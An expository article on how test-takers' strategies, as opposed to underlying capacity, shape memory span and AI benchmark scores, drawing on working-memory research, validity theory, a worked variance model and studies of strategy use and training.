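# When test and benchmark scores reflect strategy rather than capacity

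## Capacity, strategy and what a test score mixes together

A score on a psychological test or AI benchmark depends on how the test-taker approached the task as well as on ability, though people usually read it as a measure of ability alone. Psychologists have studied the effect of strategy most closely in tests of memory span, the number of items a person can repeat in order after one presentation.

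*Capacity* is the limit on what a person or system can do on a kind of task, as distinct from what it does on one occasion. *Strategy* is how a test-taker approaches a task that can be done in more than one way. Using the term for an AI system does not imply that the system makes a conscious choice. A *construct* is the ability or trait a test is meant to measure, such as working memory, the ability to keep a small amount of information ready for use in a current activity. In AI research, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

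Suppose that two people with the same memory capacity hear the digits 1 4 9 2 1 7 7 6 1 9 4 5. Both know some history. One tries to remember twelve separate digits and repeats perhaps seven of them in order. The other groups them into three dates, 1492, 1776 and 1945, and repeats all twelve. If a researcher tests them again next week with three other famous years, and both use the same strategies as before, the same gap will appear. Psychologists call scores that repeat in this way reliable, but the repetition does not show that the two people differ in capacity. The gap might well vanish on a string of random digits.

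People with different capacities can also get the same score. For example, one person with room for seven units and another with room for only four can both score seven after hearing 1 7 7 6 3 8 5. The first holds seven separate digits, while the second holds 1776 as a single date plus three digits, which makes four units.

Research on a patient who could not speak produced a similar finding by accident. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, describes the comparison group of 15 healthy adults. People usually find it harder to recall words in order when the words sound alike or are long, and psychologists take both effects as signs that people hold the words by their sound and repeat them silently. Five of the 15 did not reliably show the effects, yet their overall scores were close to the group's average. They appeared to have been using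 other memory techniques. In a follow-up with 252 volunteers, 43% did not reliably show all the effects, and those who reported using visual images or meaning did not show them. Similar scores can therefore rest on different methods, but the finding does not establish whether the people with those scores also differed in capacity.

### What counts as one item

The listener who hears dates has held larger units than the other, not more of them. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reached this idea by testing the rival hypothesis that immediate memory holds a constant amount of information. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits (one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options), so a span of seven digits holds about 23 bits. An isolated English word carries about 10 bits, so if the rival hypothesis were right, people should recall only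 two or three words. They recalled about five, compared with about nine binary digits, a far smaller drop than the hypothesis implies.

Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, the familiar units into which a person groups the input, and hardly at all to the amount of information in each. He admitted that psychologists were "not very definite" about what makes a chunk. For example, a span of five words could equally be described as a span of fifteen speech sounds. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer capacity from a score, because the same score can represent different numbers of chunks depending on how the person grouped the list.

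Miller reports a demonstration by Sidney Smith that people can remember more binary digits after learning a new way to group them. One scheme cuts a string of ones and zeros into threes and names each three with a digit from 0 to 7, so 101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 4. Eighteen binary digits become six names. Smith first measured the spans of 20 people and found 9 for binary digits and 7 for the digits 0 to 7. He then taught each group of five people one recoding scheme, with groupings of two, three, four or five binary digits, and let them study it for five or ten minutes. Binary span rose under every scheme.

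The participants' span for binary digits rose less than expected, however. A span of 7 names, each standing for three binary digits, should have given 21. Miller's explanation was that people who must still work out the translation lose part of the next group while they do so. Smith later drilled himself at length, and with groups of two he remembered 12 names, or 24 binary digits. Ten minutes of study can hardly have enlarged the participants' memory, but it had taught them a method they could not yet use fluently.

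### How span tasks are run and scored

In a simple span task, the participant only has to remember items. For *Self-reported strategy use in working memory tasks*, Ritakallio, Fellman and colleagues (2024) showed participants letters from A to I on a screen, each for one second with half a second between them. The sequences were four to nine letters long, in random order of length, and participants did not know how long the next would be. After each sequence, they clicked the letters in the order they had seen them. The score was the total number of letters recalled in the correct order.

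Complex span tasks, which Daneman and Carpenter introduced in 1980, put a second task between the items to be remembered. Operation span is a common version. The participant sees a display such as "(4 × 2) – 3 = 5 :: STORE" (from *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*), works out that the sum is correct, says so, and reads the word aloud. Another display follows, say "(6 ÷ 3) + 4 = 7 :: CLOUD", where the sum is wrong, and then perhaps a third that ends in HORSE. A cue then appears, and the participant must answer "store, cloud, horse". Lists commonly vary between two and six words. Most researchers require the words in their original order, though *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* allowed any order.

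Richmond (2021) gives the usual reasoning for adding the sums: they are thought to briefly block rehearsal (repeating the items to oneself to keep them in memory), or to reduce access to the words, so that the score better captures how people differ in storage. But a person who cannot repeat "store, cloud, horse" during the sums may still picture a horse in a store under a cloud. Logie notes that people attempt operation span in a range of ways, and that their scores vary accordingly.

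Scoring rules differ more than the single word "span" suggests. *The Role of Sustained Attention in the Production of Conjoined Noun Phrases* uses partial-credit unit scoring. For each list the researcher takes the proportion of words recalled in the correct serial order, and then averages these proportions over all lists:

score = (1/N) × Σ (words correct in list *i* ÷ length of list *i*)

where N is the number of lists. One word out of two therefore earns as much as two out of four. Take a participant who gets two words right from a list of two, three from a list of four and three from a list of six. The proportions are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. A plain count over the same lists gives 8 words out of 12, or 0.67. A rule that credits only perfect lists gives one list out of three.

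Other rules concern word order and accuracy on the sums. In *Blunted Cardiovascular Reactivity Predicts Worse Performance in Working Memory Tasks*, a participant who saw "Phone, Statue" and recalled "Statue, Phone" would get no credit, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 70% of the sums. *What do verbal fluency tasks measure?* counts a word only if the participant also judged its sum correctly. The rules about sums bear on strategy because a participant who neglects the sums gains time to repeat the words.

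Operation span ranks people in much the same order from one session to the next, according to *Static and Dynamic Measures of Human Brain Connectivity*. A stable capacity would produce that result, but so would a stable habit of turning words into pictures.

### Fixed structures and chosen processes

In *Human Memory*, Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968) based their theory on the distinction between what is fixed in memory and what the person decides. The fixed part, or structure, comprises the memory stores and the built-in processes that do not vary from one situation to another. *Control processes* are the operations that a person selects, constructs and uses at will, and they may change dramatically between tasks that look alike. Atkinson and Shiffrin compared memory to a computer with a programmer at a remote console. The structure corresponds to the hardware and any programs that the programmer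 cannot alter, and the control processes correspond to the programs that the programmer writes at the console.

Rehearsal is the control process that matters most for span, and their small calculation shows how it combines with the structure. Suppose that an item takes 1.1 seconds to decay, and that one rehearsal takes 0.25 seconds and restores the item if it begins before the decay is complete. A person who rehearses five items in a fixed order returns to each after one second and can keep all five indefinitely. (A sixth item would lengthen the gap to 1.25 seconds, which is too long.) A person who rehearses the same five items in random order will soon leave one of them too long and lose it. Items decay at the same rate for both people, but each chose a different order of rehearsal, and the score reflects only the combined effect of decay and order.

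Atkinson and Shiffrin also noted that long-term memory can sometimes supplement rehearsal, so the longest list a person gets right may exceed what rehearsal alone can hold. They suggested a lower bound on rehearsal capacity: the list length at which a person never makes an error, usually between five and eight numbers.

Control processes also include ways of making the task smaller. In one learning task, every item on a list goes with either A or B. A person can try to learn each pair, or can learn only the items that go with A and answer B to everything else. In another task, people heard all but one of a known set of digits. Madsen and Drucker told some participants beforehand to name the missing digit and told others to report the digits they had heard. Those who had to name the missing digit did better, apparently because they checked the digits off against an ordered list instead of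 rehearsing them as they came. The two answers contain the same information, so the participants who reported the digits could have checked them off too if they had known that it worked better, and their scores understated what they could do.

Linguists draw a related distinction. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated *competence*, the speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Natural speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from data that reflect it only indirectly. A psychologist who infers capacity from a span score faces a similar problem. Chomsky, however, set aside memory limitations, distraction and shifts of attention as irrelevant to grammar, whereas a memory limitation is what a span test is used to study. Competence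 is also a body of knowledge rather than a limit on how much someone can do at once.

In research on operation span, Dunlosky and Kane made a distinction much like Atkinson and Shiffrin's. Logie reports that their "algorithmic hypotheses" explain the data by the strategies people adopt, while their "architectural hypotheses" concern the organisation of the cognitive system that makes those strategies possible.

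### Where strategy ends

Knowledge, effort, practice and luck also move scores, and each of them shades into strategy somewhere.

A person's knowledge determines which ways of doing a task are open to them, and their strategy is the way they use. For example, a listener who has never heard of 1492 cannot hear the digits as a date. The skill of Miller's telegraph operator is harder to classify. A beginner hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, then words and whole phrases, and can remember longer messages at each step. The experienced operator is using a strategy if he can still attend to single dots and dashes, because hearing words is then one of several ways open to him. If he no longer can, his advantage over the beginner is better described as knowledge.

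Effort is how much work a person puts in, whatever the method. Money should affect it. In experiments that Atkinson and Shiffrin describe, Harley offered people high or low payments for learning pairs of items. When one list carried only high payments and another only low ones, people learned both at the same rate. When a single list mixed the two, they learned the high-paying pairs faster, but the list as a whole took about as long as before. The overall rate suggests that they had moved their attention and rehearsal from the low-paying pairs to the high-paying ones, which is a change of strategy rather than effort. A researcher who saw only the mixed list might conclude that people had tried harder for more money.

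Practice makes scores harder to interpret because it can produce a new strategy as well as improve an existing one. Chase and Ericsson trained one man for two years, and his digit span rose to nearly 80 while his letter span stayed at 7. Ritakallio and colleagues interpret the improvement as tied strictly to a complex method he had developed for digits. The letter result makes that interpretation persuasive, since a general increase in memory capacity should have raised his letter span too. Nobody could have told from the digit scores alone whether he had gained capacity or a strategy.

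Averaging over many trials evens out luck but doesn't remove the effect of strategy, even when the strategy involves taking chances. Sperling flashed a grid of letters at his participants and signalled, sometimes after a delay, which row to report. Some participants attended to all the rows equally, as instructed. Their errors were evenly spread, and they did poorly at long delays. Others guessed which row would be signalled and attended only to that one. Their results varied more, but they did better at the longer delays. Luck determined whether they guessed the right row on a given trial, but their higher average came from the decision to guess. One experienced participant said that he switched from attending equally to guessing once the delay passed about 0.15 seconds. His accuracy dipped at that point, which Atkinson and Shiffrin took to mean that he had switched too late. Someone who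 saw only his scores might have attributed the dip to memory itself.

Some researchers count only conscious methods as strategies. Ritakallio and colleagues define a memory strategy as "self-generated, consciously used, verbalisable". This suits their method, since they asked participants after each task to describe what they had done, and two raters sorted the answers. An answer such as "I memorised all the items" counted as no strategy. The broader definition of strategy, as the way a test-taker goes about a task when more than one is open, includes methods people use without noticing. It is more useful for interpreting scores because those methods could affect scores too. For example, Wickelgren found that people who rehearsed digits in groups of three did better than those who used groups of four or five. Someone who grouped digits in threes out of habit could gain the same advantage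 without being aware of a strategy to report.

Chomsky similarly argued that speakers master grammatical rules they are unaware of, and that what they say about their own knowledge may be wrong, though it can still be valuable evidence. Atkinson and Shiffrin thought of control processes as voluntary, but when an experiment's design did not settle which process people were using, they recommended fitting models to the data as well as questioning the participants carefully.

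## Why a consistent score can measure the wrong thing

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that recurs when people take the test again. If a span test has a reliability of 0.80, then 80% of the variance (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) comes from differences between people that recur. The other 20% comes from luck, lapses of attention and anything else that changes from one measurement to the next. *Validity* is how well a score supports the interpretation people give it, for example that someone who recalls eight words has a larger working memory capacity than someone who recalls five.

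A researcher can estimate reliability from the scores alone, by giving the test twice and correlating the results. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive linear relation.) But these scores don't show what the test measures. To judge validity, the researcher needs evidence from outside the test, usually including a *criterion*, a separate measure such as reading comprehension that the score should predict.

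### A score in three parts

A small model shows how far reliability and validity can diverge. Write each person's score as

X = C + S + E

where C is the part due to capacity, S is what the person's usual strategy adds or takes away, and E is error, which is new at every measurement. The three parts are independent, so people with large capacities are no likelier than others to use a good strategy. (That may well be false, and much of the dispute over whether strategy belongs to the ability turns on it.)

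Let the variance of C be 0.5, that of S 0.3 and that of E 0.2. The variances of independent parts add up, so the variance of the score is 1. Both capacity and the usual strategy carry over to the next session, which gives

reliability = (0.5 + 0.3) / 1 = 0.80

Few researchers would object to a test with that reliability. Its correlation with capacity is lower:

correlation with capacity = 0.5 / (√1 × √0.5) = 0.71

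The numerator, 0.5, is the variance that the score and capacity share. The denominator is the product of their standard deviations, which are the square roots of their variances. Squaring the correlation, 0.71, gives 0.5, so capacity accounts for only half of the variance in scores.

Reliability sets a maximum for validity but no minimum. A score with a reliability of 0.80 cannot correlate more than √0.80, or 0.89, with capacity, and it reaches that figure only if capacity is the only thing that repeats. In a group of people with identical capacities, strategy could account for all of the repeatable variance, which is 80% of the total. The test would be just as reliable, but differences in scores would not reflect differences in capacity.

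If reading comprehension correlates 0.60 with capacity and not at all with strategy or error, its correlation with the score is 0.60 × 0.71, or 0.42. Capacity then accounts for 36% of the variance in comprehension, but a researcher who treated the score as a measure of capacity would put the figure at 18%.

Psychologists' standard correction for unreliable measures does not solve this problem. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which here gives 0.42 / 0.89, or 0.47, still well below 0.60. The correction removes the effect of error, but everything consistent in the scores is still treated as what the researcher wanted to measure.

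The consistent part of a real span score can also differ between versions of the same test. *Computer-paced versus experimenter-paced working memory span tasks* (Bailey, 2012) describes a computerised operation span task that De Neys and colleagues designed for group testing. Its internal consistency was 0.74, and its correlation with the traditional task was 0.50, or 0.70 after correction for unreliability. Squaring 0.70 gives about 0.5, so the two versions shared roughly half of their consistent variation. The rest might come from strategy or from something else about working in a group at a computer, but we can't tell which from these coefficients.

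### What happens when strategy stops varying

Suppose next that a researcher gets everyone to use the same strategy and changes nothing else, which is easier to write down than to arrange. The variance of S drops to zero and the variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.7. Then

reliability = 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71

correlation with capacity = √(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.85

correlation with the criterion = 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51

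The test has become less reliable but more valid. Error has not increased, but it now makes up a larger share of a smaller total variance in scores. A test developer who chose between the two versions by reliability alone would pick the worse measure of capacity.

People may also change strategy between sessions. If each person chooses a strategy at the start of every session, regardless of the previous choice, and keeps to it until the session ends, only capacity carries over between sessions, so the retest reliability is 0.50. Both capacity and strategy stay the same within a session, so if the researcher splits a session into two equivalent sets of lists, each long enough to have the variances given above, the two sets of scores correlate 0.80.

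| | Each person keeps a usual strategy | Everyone uses the same strategy | Each person picks a new strategy every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within a session | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Retest reliability | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with capacity | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with the criterion | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Researchers often report only the consistency within a session, because they can calculate it without retesting anyone. That figure is the same in the first and third columns, so it cannot distinguish a lasting habit from a choice someone made that day. A retest can distinguish the two. If consistency is high within a session and much lower between sessions, something lasted for the session and then changed. It could be strategy, though sleep or mood would produce the same pattern. A lasting habit is harder to detect because it produces no gap between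 the two figures.

It is also the harder case to cure. If people pick new strategies each time, the average of two sessions correlates 0.82 with capacity, and the average of very many sessions comes close to 1, because good and bad choices cancel out. If they keep their usual strategies, two sessions give 0.75 and no number of sessions gives more than 0.79. More testing makes the average more precise, but part of what it measures so precisely is strategy. (The same limit applies to repeated runs of an AI system that takes the same route to its answers every time.)

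### Equal reliability, weaker prediction

Psychologists have found a case much like this in reading span, a complex span task in which participants read sentences and remember a word for each. In the version Bailey describes, people judge whether sentences such as "Lori left the engine on and parked the grape" make sense, then recall the last word of each.

Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Reading Span Test and Its Predictive Power for Reading Comprehension Ability*, compared two ways of giving the test. In the self-paced version, participants decided when to go on to the next sentence. In the experimenter-paced version, an experimenter showed the next sentence as soon as the participant finished the last one, so participants could still read at their own speed but had no spare time between sentences.

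The two versions were equally reliable, and people used similar types of strategies in both. But scores from the self-paced version had lower correlations with reading comprehension and with verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Friedman and Miyake attributed the difference to the extra time people took to carry out their strategies. Bailey reports that participants spent longer on the self-paced trials, and that those who spent longer recalled more. When Friedman and Miyake controlled for reading time, the correlation between self-paced scores and comprehension rose.

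Friedman and Miyake write in their own summary that the extra time reduced the correlations. Bailey goes further and writes that self-paced scores were not related to comprehension. Either way, a researcher who checked only the reliability of the two versions would have thought them interchangeable. Asking participants which strategies they had used would not have helped much, since the types were similar. The versions differed in how much time people had for those strategies, and people evidently used that time to different extents.

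In the model, two versions of a test can be equally reliable but predict a criterion unequally if strategy makes up more of the repeatable variance in one version and capacity makes up less. Suppose the self-paced version has the original variances of 0.5 for capacity, 0.3 for strategy and 0.2 for error, while the experimenter-paced version has 0.65, 0.15 and 0.2. Both have a reliability of 0.80, but the self-paced version correlates 0.71 with capacity and 0.42 with the criterion, compared with 0.81 and 0.48 for the experimenter-paced version. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the experiment.

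However, reading time is an imprecise measure of strategy. People may spend longer on a sentence because they are rehearsing the earlier words or because they read slowly, and slow readers may also understand less. Controlling for reading time would then remove some differences in reading skill as well as strategy, and this too could raise the correlation. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the experimenters removed the spare time itself. Later researchers extended the finding to other span tasks.

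Friedman and Miyake also tested whether reading span predicts comprehension only because both depend on how fast people process sentences. Processing times correlated with storage ability but did not account for the relationship between span and comprehension. This rules out speed as the sole explanation, but it does not show that the score's predictive value comes entirely from capacity.

### What kind of fault it is

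Psychologists agree that a reliable score can mislead, but they explain why in different ways, and the explanation affects what evidence a tester should look for. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what developers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl grouped two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, as "criterion-oriented". To assess it, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion from the same people and correlates the two. Content validity concerns whether the items fairly sample the material the test is supposed to cover.

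Construct validity applies when no single criterion settles what a score means, as with working memory capacity. An investigator has to state a theory of the construct, derive predictions from it, and check them against the scores. If span measured only capacity, Sidney Smith's short lessons in grouping should not have raised it, but they did. This is evidence against reading the score as pure capacity, however reliable the test may be.

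A weak correlation between self-paced span and comprehension could mean either that the test measures capacity badly or that capacity matters little to reading. Friedman and Miyake compared the self-paced test with a second version, which correlated more strongly with comprehension. This suggests that the self-paced test measures capacity badly.

A successful prediction can be just as ambiguous. With the original variances, suppose that comprehension correlates 0.60 with capacity and 0.40 with strategy, perhaps because people who link words into a story do something similar when they read. The score then correlates 0.64 with comprehension, compared with 0.60 for capacity itself. If everyone is made to use one strategy, the score's correlation with comprehension falls to 0.55, even though the score now measures capacity better. An admissions officer who only wants to predict reading should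 therefore prefer the mixed score, but a psychologist who wants to know whether capacity affects reading should not. The psychologist also cannot use the size of the correlation to decide which test is a purer measure of capacity.

In *Construct Validity*, Susan Embretson (1983) distinguished two things that such studies tend to conflate. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to produce their answers. *Nomothetic span* concerns how the scores correlate with other measures ("span" here does not refer to memory). A test's scores can correlate well with other measures even when researchers know little about how people produce their answers. In the reading span experiment, the correlations with comprehension and the SAT belong to nomothetic span, and the reading times are evidence about construct representation. The distinction is particularly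 useful for studying strategy because researchers cannot tell from correlations alone whether two people reached the same score in different ways.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick objected to treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds of evidence that could substitute for one another. He combined them into a single judgement about what a score means, which also covered the consequences of using it, a view he had largely set out in 1989. On his account, a test can go wrong by covering too little of the construct or by picking up *construct-irrelevant variance*, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Such variation can be perfectly repeatable. In the model, S is construct-irrelevant if the tester claims that the score measures capacity. If the tester claims that it measures how well people remember lists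 by any means, S is part of the construct and only the error is unwanted.

Suppose a teacher takes a low span score as a sign of small capacity and gives a child shorter instructions and easier work. If the child scored low only because nobody had shown her how to group the items, a lesson in grouping might have helped her more. The score is equally reliable whether it reflects small capacity or not knowing how to group.

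*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of validity but do not constitute it. Suppose all the repeatable variance in a span test (0.8) comes from strategy, and strategy correlates 0.60 with comprehension. The score would then correlate 0.54 with comprehension, higher than the 0.42 in the original example. The test would still be invalid as a measure of capacity, because differences in capacity caused none of the differences in score.

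The definition is less helpful when scores have mixed causes. The original test counts as valid because capacity causes some of the variation. So would a test on which capacity contributed 0.05, strategy 0.75 and error 0.2, although its scores would correlate only 0.22 with capacity. *The importance of ideas*, Newton's presentation on theories of validity, describes this in terms from signal processing, where the attribute's effect on the score is the signal, random error is noise, and systematic effects of anything else are interference. A test that picks up the signal is valid on Borsboom and colleagues' definition, but noise and interference may still make it useless for measurement. Anyone using span scores therefore still needs to know how large S is. The condition that the attribute must exist is not trivial either. If Miller's chunks have no definite boundaries, it is hard to define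 exactly the capacity whose variation is supposed to cause the scores.

AI researchers have adopted the older term "construct validity". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. GSM8K, for example, targets multi-step mathematical reasoning by giving models school mathematics problems and counting the answers that exactly match the correct ones. A high score shows that a model can produce correct answers to these problems, but the claim that it reasons in several steps needs further support.

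Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for AI language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Agreement was moderate when two reviewers coded the same articles, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, many developers gave readers little help judging whether a difference between two systems would repeat, and many gave no evidence that it reflected the ability in the benchmark's name.

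Some of the construct-irrelevant variance in benchmarks comes from the required answer format. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, a strict format for computer data. A model may solve a problem but lose the point because it misplaced a bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can follow the format, and allowing them to retry, so that a formatting failure is not counted as a failure to reason.

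## How rehearsal and other strategies change memory span scores

The three-part model of a score assumed that strategy had a variance of 0.3. To measure how much strategy affects real span scores, psychologists either ask people how they tried to remember each list or teach them a strategy and retest them. Recall differs clearly with the strategy people report using. The teaching experiments are harder to interpret, and several attempts to improve recall by making people rehearse more have failed.

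### What each strategy does to a list

Suppose a participant has to repeat six words in order: phone, eagle, doctor, lobster, candle, river. The simplest approach is to just read each word as it appears.

She can also repeat the words to herself. In *fixed rehearsal* she repeats the current word until the next one replaces it. In *cumulative rehearsal* she goes back to the start each time, saying "phone", then "phone, eagle", then "phone, eagle, doctor" and so on. She says 21 words in all, including "phone" six times and "river" once. This gives her practice at saying the words in the order she must recall them, and she returns to the early ones before they have had long to fade. In Atkinson and Shiffrin's calculation, a regular rotation like this could keep five items in memory indefinitely.

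Cumulative rehearsal takes time, however. Tan and Ward (2008) showed people lists of six words and asked them to do any rehearsing aloud. Souza and Oberauer (2018), in *Does articulatory rehearsal help immediate serial recall?*, report that participants mostly just read out each word when the words came one per second. At 2.5 or 5 seconds per word, they often repeated all the words shown so far.

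Grouping cuts the list into shorter runs. A participant who pauses after every third word of a six-word list has two short lists to remember instead of one long one. An experiment in *A matter of emphasis* suggests that rhythm alone can affect recall. People rehearsed lists in pairs or in threes, which put the stress on different items. The grouping also changed how well they recalled each position and which items they swapped. Other groups depend on meaning, such as dates in a string of digits. Like Miller's chunks, these reduce the number of units to remember, but only if the person knows something that links the items.

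With interactive imagery, the participant combines two or more words in one mental picture, such as a doctor listening to a lobster's chest. She later recalls the picture and names what is in it. The picture does not show the order of the words, so she may remember all of them and still lose credit if scoring requires the original order. She may also answer "nurse" instead of "doctor" or "crab" instead of "lobster".

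A participant can remember the order of a list of words by putting them into a sentence or story. For example, "Phone the eagle's doctor, because a lobster threw her candle in the river" contains phone, eagle, doctor, lobster, candle and river in sequence. But she has to invent the story as the words arrive, and if she forgets one part, she may also forget the words after it.

### What people report, list by list

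Dunlosky and Kane (2007) asked participants which strategy they had used on each list. In the delayed version, participants finished the whole span task, then saw each list again, including the sums, and chose what they had done with the words: read them, repeated them, made a sentence, formed an image, grouped them by meaning, or something else. In the immediate version, they answered right after recalling each list. The two kinds of report agreed closely, so people apparently do not forget their strategies by the end of the task.

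Multiple-choice questions about strategy might also suggest strategies to people. Ritakallio and colleagues prefer open questions because their earlier research suggested that multiple-choice questions could affect memory performance. Delayed reports avoid this problem within a task because people see the options only after the last list, but the options could still influence the next task.

Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane (2008) collected delayed strategy reports from 148 students, who did operation span and, a week later, reading span. Each task had 15 lists of three to seven words, and the experimenter controlled the pace. The table gives the average share of lists on which students reported each strategy and the average proportion of words they recalled on those lists.

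| Reported strategy | Operation span: share of lists | Operation span: recall | Reading span: share of lists | Reading span: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 32% | .48 | 35% | .46 |
| Repetition | 34% | .56 | 34% | .53 |
| Imagery | 11% | .66 | 8% | .62 |
| Sentence | 10% | .55 | 11% | .61 |
| Meaningful grouping | 7% | .65 | 7% | .61 |
| Other | 6% | .47 | 5% | .37 |

Students reported using an elaborative strategy (imagery, a sentence or a meaningful group) on 28% of the operation span lists and 26% of the reading span lists. In operation span, they recalled 64% of the words on those lists, compared with 54% on lists they had only read or repeated. In reading span, they recalled 60% and 49%. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations in both tasks, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Students did not report more elaboration in the second week than in the first,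 which suggests that the strategy menu had not taught them new strategies.

These overall comparisons included only students who had reported both kinds of strategy, so the gap cannot arise simply because people with better memories elaborate more. It could still arise if students tended to elaborate when they were alert or when the words in a list happened to go together. They may also have been more inclined to report an image for a list they remembered well. List length probably reduced the gap. In operation span, students reported elaboration slightly more often on lists of six or seven words (29%) than on lists of three or four (24%), and people usually recall a smaller proportion of a long list.

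The rows of the table are harder to compare because different students contribute to each. Even so, elaboration was not always better. In operation span, students recalled no more with sentences than with repetition.

Elaboration was associated with much larger differences in recall when people had more time and no second task. The same students learned 40 unrelated pairs, such as "doctor–lobster", with five seconds for each pair. They recalled 66% of the pairs for which they reported an effective strategy and 17% of the rest, a difference of 1.88 standard deviations. The pace and interruptions of a span task probably limit how much elaboration helps, but they don't eliminate the benefit.

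Students who reported elaboration on more lists tended to have higher span scores, with a correlation of .28 across the two tasks combined. Reported elaboration therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in scores (.28 squared), well below the 30% in the illustrative model. This could underestimate strategy's effect, since "imagery" covers both vivid and vague pictures, and the six categories don't measure how well anyone carried out a strategy. It could also be an overestimate if people with larger capacities find it easier to elaborate.

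Ritakallio and colleagues found a less clear ranking of strategies. They sorted 200 adults' reports of their strategies into no strategy, maintenance (repetition) and manipulation. Manipulation is a broader class than elaboration because it includes grouping of any kind and attending to only part of a list. In their letter span task, which had a maximum score of 39, people who repeated the letters scored 2.4 points higher than those who reported no strategy, and people who manipulated the letters scored 2.8 points higher than those who reported none. The data favoured no difference between repetition and manipulation.

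In another task, participants saw five digits, some of which then changed, and had to report the final set. People who repeated the digits scored 3.7 points higher (out of 50) than those who manipulated them. A method that helps with a fixed list may hurt performance when the list keeps changing. But these comparisons are between different people, so differences in capacity could explain some of these differences in score.

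Children report strategies too. *Working memory strategies in children aged 7–10 years* (Hrysanidis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 63 children about how they had done each of five tasks. Between 79% and 92% described a strategy, depending on the task, and those who did scored better on three of the five. When the task was to enter spoken letters in reverse order, children who reported a strategy got an average of 6.0 lists right, compared with 2.8 for those who didn't. The six children who used a method called peel-off averaged 7.2. After hearing B, F, C, they would say the whole list to themselves and enter C, then say "B, F" and enter F, and finally enter B.

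Only five children reported using no strategy on that task, and no more than 13 did on any task. A child who said "I just remembered" may have used a method she could not describe. The interviews followed a trial of memory training, so many of the children had practised similar tasks for two weeks, although the training had not improved their performance compared with a control group.

### Teaching people a strategy

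Training studies give better evidence of cause because the researcher chooses who uses the strategy. When McNamara and Scott (2001) taught people to link the words of a list into a story, participants' span scores rose. Learning to tell a story probably did not enlarge anyone's capacity, just as Sidney Smith's lessons in grouping binary digits did not.

Turley-Ames and Whitfield (2003) taught people to rehearse, form images or link words by meaning. They tested complex span before and after the instruction and compared the gains with a control group's, since people often improve on a second attempt anyway. They told the rehearsal group to work quickly through the distracting task and spend the time they saved repeating aloud all the words presented so far. This group improved more than the control group.

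According to Souza and Oberauer, the improvement came from the extra time the rehearsal group spent on the words. When Turley-Ames and Whitfield equalised that time in a second experiment, the rehearsal group's advantage disappeared. Bailey, Dunlosky and Kane draw a more favourable result from the same research, that people told to repeat the words recalled more than people told only to read them. The two results are compatible because a control group that is free to choose its own strategy probably includes many people who already rehearse, so it is harder to beat than a group that only reads.

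Turley-Ames and Whitfield also found that span scores correlated more strongly with reading comprehension once they had controlled for strategy. The three-part model predicts this when strategy affects span but has little to do with reading. People who used the more effective strategies in operation span did not score higher in reading, so their strategies added variation to the span scores that did not help predict comprehension. Friedman and Miyake found a similar result when they removed the spare time from the reading span test.

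Researchers disagree about how well such training works in general. Ritakallio and colleagues cite several experiments in which instruction raised working memory scores, and a meta-analysis that found positive effects. They also cite studies in which instruction helped only when people tried to recall the items later. Oberauer (2019), in *Is Rehearsal an Effective Maintenance Strategy for Working Memory?*, calls the evidence for rehearsal, elaboration and refreshing items by attending to them "surprisingly weak". A story or image may leave a lasting memory of the words without helping much in the first few seconds, when a span test measures recall.

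Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) recorded a far larger gain in the student whom Chase and Ericsson trained for two years. He began with an ordinary span of 7 digits and reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. Nobody taught him a method, but he was a keen runner and began to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits made no plausible time, he could treat them as an age or a date.

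These groups cannot account for the whole increase. Seven groups of four digits would give a span of only 28, and a span of 79 requires about twenty groups. The student also learned to arrange the groups into larger groups. He stored the running times in long-term memory and used this arrangement to retrieve them in order.

His letter span, which stayed at about 7, is an unusually good control because the same man took both tests after the same years of practice, and he could not encode letters as running times. But his results show the effect of a strategy in one volunteer after hundreds of hours of practice. Most people who take a digit span test have had no such practice, so strategy will produce much smaller differences between their scores.

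### Whether rehearsal itself helps

Rehearsal is the strategy people report most often in verbal span tasks, on a third to a half of trials. People who rehearse more also recall more. Souza and Oberauer combined Tan and Ward's results with their own and found a correlation of .46 between cumulative rehearsal and recall. Rehearsal could be preserving the words, but the correlation could equally arise because people with better memory are able to rehearse more, since they have forgotten fewer of the words.

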